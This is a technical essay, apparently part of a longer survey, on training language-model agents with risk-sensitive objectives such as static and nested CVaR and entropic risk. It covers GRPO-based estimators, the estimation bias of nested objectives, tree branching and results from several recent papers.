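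One can also weaken time consistency, and *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) surveys several ways to do so. The weakest versions require only that a position be acceptable today if it will be acceptable in every state tomorrow, or that it be rejected today if it will be rejected in every state tomorrow. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Weber that, for measures that do not penalise diversification, these rules lead to shortfall risk measures. A shortfall risk measure is the smallest amount that, added to the return, brings the average of some loss function down to a set limit. Bensaid and colleagues show that under full time consistency the loss function has to be linear or exponential, which leads back to the mean and the entropic measure.

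A third option is to give up the first condition and let the value depend on when uncertainty resolves. Beiglböck and colleagues replace the distribution of the final outcome with what they call its adapted law, which also records how information about the outcome arrives. For a two-step episode, the adapted law is a distribution over conditional return distributions. At the midpoint, the single-command agent always has a 90% chance of success, while the table-by-table agent is equally likely to have an 80% chance or to be certain of success. Both average to 90%, and returns sampled from the prompt show only this average.

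Suppose a nested measure depends only on the adapted law and satisfies both a continuity condition and the condition on unlikely losses. Then each of its one-step measures depends only on the conditional distribution of the next step's value. Nested CVaR is one such nested measure.

Beiglböck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gamble that resolves in either the first period or the second. If both steps use α = 0.2, a 10 per cent chance of failure that resolves entirely in one step has a nested CVaR of 0.5, whichever step it is. If the second step uses α = 0.5 instead, the nested CVaR is still 0.5 for early resolution but 0.8 for late resolution. When both steps use the same α, as in the table above, the nested value differs from the static one only if some of the uncertainty resolves in each step.

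### One return from each visited state

Rollouts pass through intermediate states, and the training system has their transcripts. The table-by-table agent's transcripts would show the other process running. Someone who knew to look for it could sort the episodes by whether it appeared and calculate the failure rate in each set.

Sorting returns by intermediate state works if the same states recur. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that if the intermediate variable has finitely many possible values, an estimate made separately for each value converges as fast as an ordinary average. *RA-PbRL* also assumes a finite set of states, so it can estimate the probabilities of moving between them and calculate a nested objective even though feedback comes only once per episode.

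The transcripts of language-model agents soon diverge, so after a turn or two each visited state usually has only one continuation in the data, and therefore one return. Pooling returns across different transcripts requires deciding which transcripts are alike for the purpose of predicting failure.

One sampled return per state is enough for an unbiased estimate of the mean. If the chance of failure from a state is p, the return is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 − p. A single return is a very noisy estimate of that mean, but the noise averages out over many states.

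A single return from a state is not enough for an unbiased estimate of the state's conditional CVaR. If the return is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, the conditional CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1 − 5p for p up to 0.2 and 0 for any higher p. The average of any function g of the return is (1 − p) × g(1) + p × g(0), which is a straight line in p. The CVaR has a bend at p = 0.2, so no choice of g gives the right average for every p. With m independent returns from the state, the average of any function of them is a polynomial in p of degree at most m. A polynomial cannot have such a bend either, so no fixed number of returns gives an unbiased estimate of conditional CVaR.

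Suppose we treat the single return observed from each state after the prompt as that state's entire distribution. The CVaR of a single number is that number, so the estimated risk-to-go of each of these states would equal the episode's final return. At the prompt, we would then average the worst fifth of the final returns, which is static CVaR. This gives 0.5 for both agents, even though the table-by-table agent's nested CVaR is 0.

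### Noise inside a nonlinear function

Even if several returns from each state were available, the estimate of each state's risk-to-go would still be noisy, and averaging does not remove the bias that noise causes when it passes through a nonlinear function. For example, if the true value is 3 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the estimate is right on average, but its square is 4 or 16, which averages 10 instead of 9.

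*On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) uses a similar function to prove that this kind of bias is unavoidable in general. The squared distance from the true value is zero when the estimate is exact and positive otherwise, so noise in the estimate can only raise the function's average and lower the average of its negative.

Nested CVaR has two opposing biases. One is that the estimate for each state tends to be too high, because CVaR is a maximum over thresholds b, and with a small sample the chosen threshold partly fits noise. In the contested state, the true CVaR is 0. With five returns, the worst fifth is the single worst return, and all five succeed with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the estimate averages 0.33.

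For a given average level of noise in the state values, the estimate at the prompt tends to be too low, because the worst fifth of the estimated values tends to include states whose sampled returns were low by chance. Each of the single-command agent's midway states has about a 41 per cent chance of at least one failure in five sampled returns. States with a failure get an estimated value of 0 and fill the worst fifth, so the nested estimate is 0 instead of 0.5.

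With an unlimited number of midway states, the nested estimates are as follows.

| Returns per midway state | Single-command agent | Table-by-table agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Exact value | 0.5 | 0 |

With one or five returns per state, the estimates do not distinguish between the agents at all. Even with a hundred returns per state, the estimate for the single-command agent is little more than half the correct value. More episodes from the prompt cannot correct these errors, because the table already assumes an unlimited number of such episodes.

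The bias shrinks as the number of returns per state, m, grows. For a single level of nesting, *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) restates a result that the leading term of the bias is proportional to 1/m under certain smoothness conditions, so doubling m roughly halves the bias.

Estimation becomes much harder with many levels of nesting. Rainforth and colleagues show that, for functions that need not be smooth, the guaranteed mean squared error falls in proportion to T^(−1/(D+1)), where T is the total number of samples and D is the number of levels beyond an ordinary average. An episode of thirty turns has D = 29, so halving the error takes 2³⁰ times as many samples, or about a billion times. Their results are for functions of conditional means, and CVaR adds a search for a threshold at each level, so the figure is only a guide, but it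 shows why researchers try to avoid brute-force simulation for nested objectives. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, covers only a class of risk measures that a model can learn without such simulation.

### The mean of a function of the final return

Rainforth and colleagues identify an important case in which one return per state is sufficient. If the outer function is linear, the two levels of averaging merge into one. For any function f of the final return,

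E[f(R)] = E[ E[f(R) | sₜ] ].

The average return over all episodes equals the average of the states' conditional averages, and a single return from each state is an unbiased estimate of that state's conditional average.

Returns sampled from the prompt are enough to estimate any proposed objective that can be written as the mean of a function of the final return, given a few numbers that describe the prompt-level return distribution.

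| Objective | Number needed at the prompt | Function of the final return |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | none | R |
| Static CVaR | threshold b | b − (b − R)+/α |
| Entropic risk | none | exp(−βR) |
| Mean minus λ × variance | mean return μ | R − λ(R − μ)² |
| Nested CVaR | no such number is enough | none exists |

Entropic risk takes the logarithm after averaging, so the logarithm applies once, to the prompt-level average, and not to a noisy estimate at each state. For static CVaR and the variance penalty, the number in the middle column changes as the agent learns, so the training algorithm has to keep updating it.

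Returns sampled from the starting prompt cannot determine nested CVaR, as the two agents show. Both agents have the same distribution of returns at the prompt, so every statistic of that distribution, including the mean of any function of the return, is the same for both. Yet their nested CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.

An objective can pass the test without being easy to plan for. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, when rewards are undiscounted, linear and exponential functions of the return are the only ones whose average an algorithm can optimise exactly by working backwards from the end, one state at a time. This holds even if the algorithm keeps the full return distribution for every state.

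Static CVaR passes the test, but planning backward for it requires including the running threshold in the state. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) credits this extension to Bäuerle and Ott (2011).

The test allows only a few numbers per prompt. Nested CVaR would also pass if the test allowed numbers for every state. Nested CVaR is a weighted mean of the final returns, and each episode's weight is the product of the factors by which the imaginary opponent changes the probabilities along the way. For the table-by-table agent, the opponent doubles the probability of the contested state and then multiplies the probability of failure there by five. Failed episodes get a weight of 10 and successful ones a weight of 0, so the weighted mean is 0. For the single-command agent, failed episodes get a weight of 5 and successful ones a weight of about 0.56, so the weighted mean is 0.5. Choosing these weights requires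 the risk-to-go of the states along each episode, which the returns alone do not contain.

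## Training on whole-episode risk with rollout groups alone

Rollout groups are enough to estimate static CVaR and the entropic measure, so they are also enough to train an agent on either. Doing so changes only the weight GRPO gives each episode. Training is difficult, however, because small groups rarely contain the bad episodes on which the objective depends.

### The gradient of static CVaR

A training step for static CVaR has four parts:

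1. Sample a group of G episodes from the prompt.
2. Set the threshold b to the group's α-quantile, the lowest return in the group that at least a fraction α of the episodes do not exceed.
3. Weight each episode by −(b − R)+/α, so that episodes above the threshold get zero and worse episodes get larger negative weights.
4. Change the probability of every action in the episode in proportion to that weight.

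The weights come from differentiating the threshold formula for CVaR. The probability of an episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies, and only the model's part depends on the parameters θ. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so for any function f of the return,

∇E[f(R)] = E[ f(R) × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ],

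where aₜ is the action at turn t and hₜ is the history before it. For static CVaR, f(R) = b − (b − R)+/α. The constant b drops out because the probabilities of all episodes always sum to one, which leaves

∇CVaR_α(R) = −(1/α) × E[ (b − R)+ × Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The best threshold b also shifts as the model changes. If only one threshold maximises the formula, this shift adds nothing to the gradient, because the formula is flat in b at its maximum. Averaging over the group gives the estimator that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) attributes to Tamar and colleagues (2015).

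Suppose eight runs of the migration return 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 4 and −20, and α = 0.2. The tail holds 1.6 runs, so the threshold is the second-worst return, 4, and only the run that returned −20 falls below it.

| Return | Shortfall below 4 | CVaR weight | CVaR weight minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (three episodes) | 0 | 0 | +15 | +5 |
| 9 (two episodes) | 0 | 0 | +15 | +4 |
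| 8 | 0 | 0 | +15 | +3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | +15 | −1 |
| −20 | 24 | −120 | −105 | −25 |

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, leaves the average gradient unchanged apart from a small change in scale. It also shows that static CVaR treats all seven surviving episodes alike, so the run in which six tables never arrived is reinforced as strongly as a perfect one.

A shorter way to get these numbers is to cap every return at the threshold b and run GRPO on the capped returns, since −(b − R)+ equals min(R, b) − b. The capped returns are seven 4s and one −20, with a mean of 1, so the advantages are +3 and −21, which are the values in the table multiplied by α. However, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation must be left out, because it removes the effect of how bad the one bad episode was. With seven equal capped returns and one lower one, it gives advantages of +0.38 and −2.65 whether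 the bad episode returned 3 or −2,000.

Every turn in an episode gets the same weight, but the agent can still learn to act differently in different states. As in ordinary GRPO, misplaced credit and blame roughly cancel over many groups, while a command that is dangerous only when another process has locked a table accumulates negative weight in transcripts that show the lock. Because the model reads the transcript before it acts, it can learn to be careful when the table is locked and quick otherwise, without an estimate of the distribution of returns from the locked state. It still learns the caution that the static objective favors.

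### Carrying the threshold through the episode

To follow a static CVaR plan, the agent has to update the running threshold, the reward it still needs to reach b, at every turn. Write cₜ for its value after turn t, with c₀ = b:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ − rₜ₊₁.

The agent then chooses the action that minimises the average shortfall of future reward below cₜ. Luo and Delage describe Bäuerle and Ott's version, which tracks the reward earned so far and gives zero reward until the last step, when the reward is −(b − total reward)+. The task then has the form of a standard reinforcement-learning problem with a sparse reward.

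Suppose b = 8 and the agent has dealt with six of the ten tables. It can copy the other four slowly, which is certain to deliver two before the deadline, or in bulk, which delivers all four with probability 0.8 and none otherwise. If all six earlier tables arrived, the running threshold is 2. Slow copying then has no shortfall and bulk copying has an average shortfall of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the agent should copy slowly. If only four of the six arrived, the remaining work is the same but the running threshold is 4. Slow copying then falls short by 2 and bulk copying by an average of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the agent should copy in bulk.

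A language model's transcript already supplies part of this. It records the commands and replies, so a model that can count the tables that arrived can work out what it has earned, unless a hidden test decides the score. The transcript does not contain b. During training on one prompt, b changes slowly, and the model may absorb it into its parameters, but then changing b requires retraining. The alternative is to write b into the prompt. If all the reward comes at the end of the episode, as in most language-model training, the running threshold stays at b throughout.

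On long tasks, agent software often drops or summarises the oldest turns to fit a limited context. This can remove both the record of what the agent has earned and a threshold written at the top of the context. The software can avoid this by tracking the score and telling the agent at every turn how many points it still needs. A critic could take the same number as an input, but training with rollout groups does not require a critic.

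### Entropic weights

For the entropic measure, differentiating −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)] in the same way gives each episode the advantage

Aᵢ = (1/β) × (1 − wᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(−βRᵢ) / (group average of exp(−βR)).

In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) derive this formula with the opposite sign for β. They replace GRPO's advantage with it, without dividing by the standard deviation, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

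For the eight returns above and β = 0.1, the weight w is 0.28 for a return of 10, 0.51 for 4 and 5.67 for −20. The corresponding advantages are +7.2, +4.9 and −46.7. Unlike CVaR, the entropic measure gives the perfect run a larger advantage than the run that lost six tables.

Rollout groups estimate entropic risk poorly when bad returns are rare. Suppose an agent returns 10 in 99 per cent of episodes and −20 in the rest, and β = 0.3. The true entropic value is −4.7. About 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no −20 return, so they give an estimate of 10 and no update. A group with one −20 return gives an estimate of −13.1. The weight on that return should be about 99, but no weight in a group of eight can exceed 8, because the −20 return's exponential dominates the average in the denominator.

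For a single prompt, one could drop the logarithm and maximise the average of −exp(−βR), which ranks policies in the same order and has an unbiased gradient. However, the weights on different episodes would vary enormously. In this example a disaster would count about 8,000 times as much as a success, so training would consist of long runs of small updates with an occasional very large one.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, give a general method that works for both CVaR and the entropic measure. When an objective is not a plain average of rewards, the method uses the group to estimate how much the objective would change if each response became slightly more likely. It then runs GRPO as usual, with these estimates in place of the rewards. They prove that, for a family of objectives based on picking the best of several responses,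 the squared error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the group size. The proof requires the objective to weight responses smoothly by rank, which CVaR does not do because its weight jumps to zero at the threshold.

Takakura and colleagues tested their method on best-of-N selection, with groups of eight. In one experiment, Mistral 7B had to serve some users who wanted responses of length 50 and others who wanted 150. Ordinary GRPO produced medium-length responses, while the new method produced both short and long ones. They note that the algorithm also applies to the worst of N responses, although their convergence proof doesn't cover that case. Training on the worst of N would be a smoother form of risk aversion than CVaR, but they did not test it.

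### How many episodes the tail needs

With 16 episodes and α = 0.05, the tail holds 0.8 of an episode, so the group's α-quantile is its worst return. No episode falls below that return, so every shortfall is zero and the procedure above gives no update, however bad the worst episode is. The same happens whenever α × G is 1 or less, including at α = 0.2 with the groups of four that He and colleagues used for their Minecraft agent.

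| Group size | Episodes in the tail, α = 0.2 | Episodes in the tail, α = 0.05 | Groups that contain a 1-in-100 failure | Groups that contain a 1-in-1,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 47.4% | 6.2% |

One can keep a running estimate b of the threshold for each prompt and update it after each group. The change in b is proportional to 1 − (share of episodes below b)/α, so b rises when that share is less than α and drops when it is greater. This works if training returns to the same prompt often enough.

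Even with a good threshold, rare failures seldom appear in the sampled episodes. If a failure happens once in a thousand episodes, an agent needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) derives that, for a CVaR constraint estimated from N episodes, the leading term of the estimate's relative variance is proportional to 1/(αN). At α = 0.05, the estimate therefore needs roughly twenty times as many episodes as an ordinary average to reach the same precision.

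Pooling episodes across prompts gives a larger tail sample, but it measures a different risk from the tail of each prompt. A batch of 64 prompts with 16 episodes each has about 51 episodes in its worst 5 per cent. If some tasks are much harder than others, their episodes fill the pooled tail whatever the agent does, and a rare disaster on an easy task is ranked against routine failures on hard ones.

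### Losing the signal from success

Plain CVaR training can be slow because it ignores differences among episodes above the threshold. Luo and Delage call this problem "blindness to success", a term from Greenberg and colleagues (2022). They add that the gradient can fall to zero when all the returns in the tail are equal.

For example, suppose an episode earns 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with eight episodes in a group and α = 0.2. If one episode fails, the threshold stays at 1 and the failed episode gets a negative weight. If two fail, the threshold drops to 0, so all shortfalls are zero and the group provides no training signal. An agent that fails often therefore gets less signal than one that seldom fails. Ordinary GRPO loses its signal only when all the returns in a group are the same, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

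*Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the episodes and caps their returns at the threshold. As Luo and Delage explain, the method also spreads the capped return over the steps. Each step's reward is the change in min(reward earned so far, cap). With a cap of 4, the agent gets one point for each of the first four tables and nothing for the next six. If it then loses thirty points, its total falls from 10 to −20, but the capped total falls from 4 to −20, so the step's reward is −24. The method significantly improved on baseline CVaR policy gradients in several environments, though some results were sensitive to the lower limit on the cap. This limit matters early in training, when a failing agent's threshold is so low that the agent would otherwise get no credit for its few successes.

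Luo and Delage's own remedy uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles in the tail. They write the objective as a weighted sum of CVaR and this average, which changes how the agent learns but not what it maximises. The quantile part has a turn-by-turn recursion, so the algorithm can learn from all the data, including good episodes. In test domains where they could verify risk-averse behaviour, the combination substantially improved on CVaR policy gradients and consistently beat other methods. But the recursion relies on a learned value for each state and quantile level, so this remedy needs a critic again.

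Pass-or-fail rewards have a more basic limitation that no estimator can remove. For one prompt, the success probability p determines the whole return distribution, and neither static CVaR nor the entropic measure falls when p rises. Maximising p is therefore optimal under both, as it is under the mean. If the agent at the locked table gets 0 both for handing back partial work and for ruining the database, it has no reason to prefer handing back the work. Static risk aversion can change its behaviour on a given task only if different bad outcomes receive different rewards.

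### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied the CVaR gradient to GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews positively and other texts without toxicity, and each episode was a single response. To keep the model learning from successful episodes, Chaudhary and colleagues started with one already fine-tuned on positive examples. They trained on whole batches for the first iterations, then on a steadily smaller share of each batch, keeping only the worst episodes.

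In tests with GPT-2, the risk-averse model scored higher than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. For one review opening with a sentiment score of −2.99, the ordinary model's continuation scored −1.50 and the risk-averse model's scored +0.69. But the opening calls the film awful and the risk-averse continuation calls the acting fantastic, so the gain in sentiment came with some loss of coherence. The method also ranks episodes in a batch that mixes prompts, so the model partly learns to raise scores more on difficult prompts.

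Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define the tail separately for each prompt. They train one model for a range of risk levels α, so a user can choose the level when running it. A small network predicts the threshold from the prompt and α, but predicts nothing about later states. It is trained by the same rule that moves b up or down after each group. Because the network is trained across many prompts, its threshold for a given prompt does not depend on one small group.

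The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, on film reviews, toxicity and a set of safety prompts. Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. These are the CVaR scores on two of the tasks, where higher is better:

| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues' method, trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
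| Same method, trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Same method, separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Liu and colleagues' single model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches the separate ones, and the gaps are well within the spread over five random seeds, which is about 0.2 on both tasks. Training at the wrong level matters. On the safety task, the model trained at 0.9 is far worse in the worst fifth of responses. But the model trained at 0.1 loses almost nothing at α = 0.8, so on that task one could train only for caution.

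Liu and colleagues also compared ways of giving the model a value of α. Changing a small set of attention parameters according to α worked better than writing α into the prompt, and added about 1 per cent to the parameter count. This is weak evidence against writing a running threshold into an agent's transcript, although a much larger model might make better use of a number in the text.

### Risk-seeking GRPO and changing coefficients

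Jiang and colleagues' method, RS-GRPO, uses entropic weights to make a model seek risk. They worry that training on the mean reward concentrates a model on solutions it already favours. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, they started a policy near an action worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 under the ordinary objective but found the best action when the objective was risk-seeking enough.

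Jiang and colleagues measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, on mathematics problems. RS-GRPO improved pass@32 over GRPO by about four percentage points on average. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one large problem set, the average over six benchmarks rose from 45.3 to 48.3 per cent, and accuracy on a single attempt from 26.6 to 28.6. They mention that the opposite sign gives risk aversion, but they ran only the neutral and risk-seeking settings. Their results therefore show that exponential weights work with rollout groups at this scale, but are not evidence that the weights make a model safer.

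Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better*, show what the entropic weights do to pass-or-fail rewards. If p̂ is the share of the group that succeeds, the entropic advantage equals GRPO's advantage without standard-deviation scaling, multiplied by

c = (e^β − 1) / (β × (1 − p̂ + p̂ × e^β)),

where positive β now means risk-seeking. At β = 2, the factor is 1.95 for a prompt that the model solves one time in ten and 0.47 for one that it solves nine times in ten, so training concentrates on hard problems. At β = −2 the two numbers swap places. A risk-averse version would learn mostly from the occasional failures on tasks that the model usually completes.

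Yu and colleagues then let β change as the model generates a response. Their method, StepRS-GRPO, is for diffusion language models, which start with masked text and reveal several tokens at a time. β depends on the share of the current block of text that is still masked. In their larger, four-billion-parameter model, β falls linearly from 1.5 when the block is fully masked towards 0.75 as tokens are revealed. Each block is four tokens long, so β returns to 1.5 every four tokens.

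Suppose 4 of the 16 responses in a group are correct. Without risk weighting, every token in a correct response has an advantage of 0.75. StepRS-GRPO gives 0.93 to a token revealed when its whole block was masked and 0.90 to one revealed when it was the last masked token in the block. For wrong responses, the values are −0.31 and −0.30 instead of −0.25.

All these values are computed from the same 16 final rewards, sampled from the prompt. Two partial responses with the same share of masked tokens get the same coefficient, even if one is almost certain to end in a correct answer and the other is almost certain to fail. StepRS-GRPO is therefore state-dependent in a much weaker sense than conditional or nested risk.

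The method's objective is also unclear. Yu and colleagues say their analysis does not show that the update optimizes an exact entropic objective for the whole trajectory. Static entropic risk uses one β for the entire episode. A nested measure could use a different β at each step, but calculating it would require the values of intermediate states, which the method never estimates.

StepRS-GRPO nonetheless outperformed GRPO in mathematics. With the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.9 to 9.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition problems and from 2.4 to 8.3 per cent on the 2025 set. Most of the benefit seems to come from seeking risk rather than from the schedule. When Yu and colleagues tested the larger model on the three harder benchmarks, the schedule beat a constant β of 1.5 by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in single-attempt accuracy and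 0.8 to 2.2 points in pass@64.

Reversing the schedule did worse in all 28 comparisons, as did averaging the weights over each prompt, so the timing may well matter. But the repeated tests only resampled answers from fixed models, without retraining them, and Yu and colleagues used the same evaluation results to choose checkpoints and schedules.

### A failure in network defence

One experiment with a tail-weighted objective ended with more catastrophic episodes. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained teams of five agents to defend a simulated company network over 500 steps. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Silva called an episode catastrophic if the average alert level passed a set limit, which corresponds to a coordinated compromise of several machines.

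The baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO with a shared critic. The CVaR version kept the critic but set the advantages to zero in all episodes except the worst tenth of each batch. In a batch of fewer than twenty episodes, only one episode keeps its advantages.

| | Episodes | Mean return | Mean of worst 10% | Catastrophic episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 200 | −3,937 | −6,226 | 1.5% |
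| CVaR version | 100 | −5,131 | −6,509 | 9.0% |
| Random valid actions | 140 | −5,149 | −6,737 | 10.7% |

The CVaR version was worse even on the measure it was supposed to improve. Silva attributes this to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes CVaR needs. The last row supports this, since it shows that the agents had barely learned to do better than random actions. But a MAPPO variant with a different network had only 1 per cent catastrophic episodes after the same 100 episodes of training, so the short run alone probably does not explain the failure.

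The comparison is weak evidence against CVaR itself, because each method was trained only once and the percentages come from nine episodes out of 100 and three out of 200. The weighting also differs from the CVaR gradient, since it multiplies the critic's advantages by a constant instead of using each episode's shortfall. The result still illustrates the danger of discarding nine tenths of the data before an agent has learned the task. Chaudhary and colleagues' gradual schedule is meant to avoid this.

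## Sampling several continuations from intermediate states

Estimating the conditional CVaR of a state requires several returns from that state, but a rollout group usually supplies only one. Without a critic, a training system can get more by saving a state and restarting the agent from it several times (branching), or by finding states that several episodes happen to share. Researchers developed both methods to estimate average returns, so that they could assign credit to each turn of an episode separately. Estimating CVaR takes more samples and a different way of combining them.

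### Growing a tree of episodes

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Tree-GRPO, which builds several trees of episodes for each prompt:

1. Run M complete episodes from the prompt. Each is the trunk of its own tree.
2. Pick N turns at random in each tree, leaving out final answers.
3. From each chosen turn, let the agent continue to the end of the task, keeping everything up to that turn unchanged.
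4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each tree has had L rounds of branching.

This gives M × (LN + 1) returns. A branch starts about halfway through an episode on average, so it takes about half as much compute as a full episode.

Tree-GRPO computes two advantages for each return, one relative to the other returns in the same tree and one relative to the returns in all the prompt's trees, and adds them. Suppose a trunk fails but a branch from turn 20 succeeds. Both episodes share the first twenty turns, so the within-tree advantages for those turns roughly cancel, and the later turns receive the credit and blame.

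Ji and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models to answer questions with a search engine. With sampling equivalent to four full episodes per prompt, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 36.8 per cent accuracy with Tree-GRPO and 31.8 per cent with GRPO on questions that need several searches. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 45.3 and 41.8 per cent. When training compared returns only within each tree, it collapsed with two branches (three returns) per tree but not with six branches. Three returns per tree were therefore too few even for a stable average.

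Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared several ways to divide a budget between trunks and branches. Their method sets a bounded target for how much more or less likely each turn should become. These are the average accuracies of Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

| Trunks | Branches per trunk | Cost in full episodes | Questions needing several searches | Research tasks |
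|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 43.7 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 44.1 | 15.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 44.1 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 43.0 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 43.3 | 11.3 |

Branching helped most on the research tasks, which take more turns. On those tasks, two trunks with two branches each matched eight separate episodes with half the compute.

### What a branching budget buys

With one round of branching, a tree costs as much as G full episodes when

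M × (1 + N/2) ≈ G.

A budget of 16 episodes is therefore enough for four trunks with six branches each, which gives 28 returns instead of 16. But six random branches from a thirty-turn trunk start from about 5.5 different turns on average, so a typical branched state has two returns, one from the trunk and one from a branch.

At α = 0.2, the CVaR estimated from two returns is the lower one. If a state leads to failure (a return of 0) one time in ten and to success (a return of 1) otherwise, this estimate averages 0.81, while the true conditional CVaR is 0.5.

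Sampling eight continuations from every turn of a thirty-turn trunk would require about as much generation as 8 × 30 × ½ = 120 full episodes, or almost 2,000 for a group of 16 trunks. Yet eight is still a small sample for estimating a tail. From a state with a 20 per cent chance of failure, the true conditional CVaR is 0, but the estimate from eight continuations averages 0.29.

Branching also cannot start from a state that no episode has reached. If 2 per cent of episodes reach a dangerous state, 72 per cent of groups of 16 episodes will not include one that does. Spending the same budget on branches from four trunks makes this worse, because 92 per cent of sets of four trunks miss the state. A branch may still reach it, but with a single round of branching, no further branches start there.

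### From averages to tails

Static CVaR needs the least change, because a tree method can train on returns capped at the threshold b, just as GRPO can. Suppose b = 4, a trunk ends at −20, and a branch from turn 27 ends at 10. The capped returns are −20 and 4, and the tree method attributes the trunk's lower return to what the agent did after turn 27. Plain GRPO on capped returns would penalize all the trunk's turns equally. For the entropic measure, −exp(−βR) replaces the capped return. In principle, branching can give turn-by-turn credit for whole-episode risk without a critic, but the experiments with these tree methods tested only average performance.

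The threshold has to come from a correctly weighted sample. Suppose 98 of 100 migration episodes succeed, and the other two reach a tangled database from which half of all continuations fail. Sampling eight continuations from each tangled state gives 16 returns, eight of them failures. Pooling these with the 98 successes gives a failure rate of 7 per cent and a static CVaR of 0 at α = 0.05. If each continuation instead counts as one eighth of an episode, the failure rate is 1 per cent and the static CVaR is 0.8. *EPIG-Tree* (Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi, 2026) describes the same problem for average returns, where a rare state with many branches has too much influence on training unless its weight reflects how often the agent reaches it.

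The method of Zou and colleagues has a different weighting problem. It works backwards through the tree and gives each turn the average credit of its sampled continuations, weighted by the model's probability of generating each continuation's next turn. The model already samples likely turns more often, so this counts their probability twice. The probabilities of long turns can differ by many orders of magnitude, so one continuation can determine almost the whole average. A tail estimate should weight independently sampled continuations equally, or it will give too little weight to the unlikely actions that cause accidents.

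Estimating conditional CVaR at a state requires several continuations from that state, because the system has to rank their returns against each other. Changing the function applied to the return is not enough. The continuations must also be independent of each other from that state onwards. If an agent deletes a table in turn 12 and five branches start from turn 20, all five returns include the loss. In a sample of what can happen after turn 10, those five returns are closer to one observation of the deletion than to five.

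### Where to branch

Random branching spends most of its budget on turns where little is at stake. Khomich and colleagues treat the choice of branches as a problem of measuring the policy gradient, the direction in which training should move the model. They separate two sources of noise in a state's contribution to that gradient. One is the choice of action, which more branches with freshly sampled actions reduce. The other is what happens after a given action, which repeated continuations from that action reduce. For a set of actions already sampled, the best number of continuations nₑ after action e satisfies

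nₑ ∝ wₑ × ‖∇ log π(aₑ | hₑ)‖ × σₑ / √cₑ.

Here wₑ is the action's weight in training, the gradient term measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the action's probability, σₑ is the standard deviation of the outcome that follows, and cₑ measures the resources needed to generate a continuation.

The outcome in this rule can be any function of the total return, including the negative shortfall below b, and the choice of function can change how the continuations are allocated. Suppose one action leads to a return of 4 or 10 with equal probability, and another to 10 in 99 per cent of cases and −20 otherwise. Both returns have a standard deviation of about 3.0, so the actions get about the same number of continuations if their costs and gradient terms are equal. If b = 4, the shortfall is always zero after the first action but has a standard deviation of 2.4 after the second, so all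 the continuations should go to the second action.

The algorithm has to estimate σₑ from a few trial continuations. With eight trials after the second action, there is a 92 per cent chance that none ends in disaster. If none does, the estimated deviation is zero and the rule assigns no more samples there. Khomich and colleagues warn that the method has this weakness when rewards are sparse. A system that trains for caution would probably need to reserve some branches for commands known to be destructive, regardless of the trial results.

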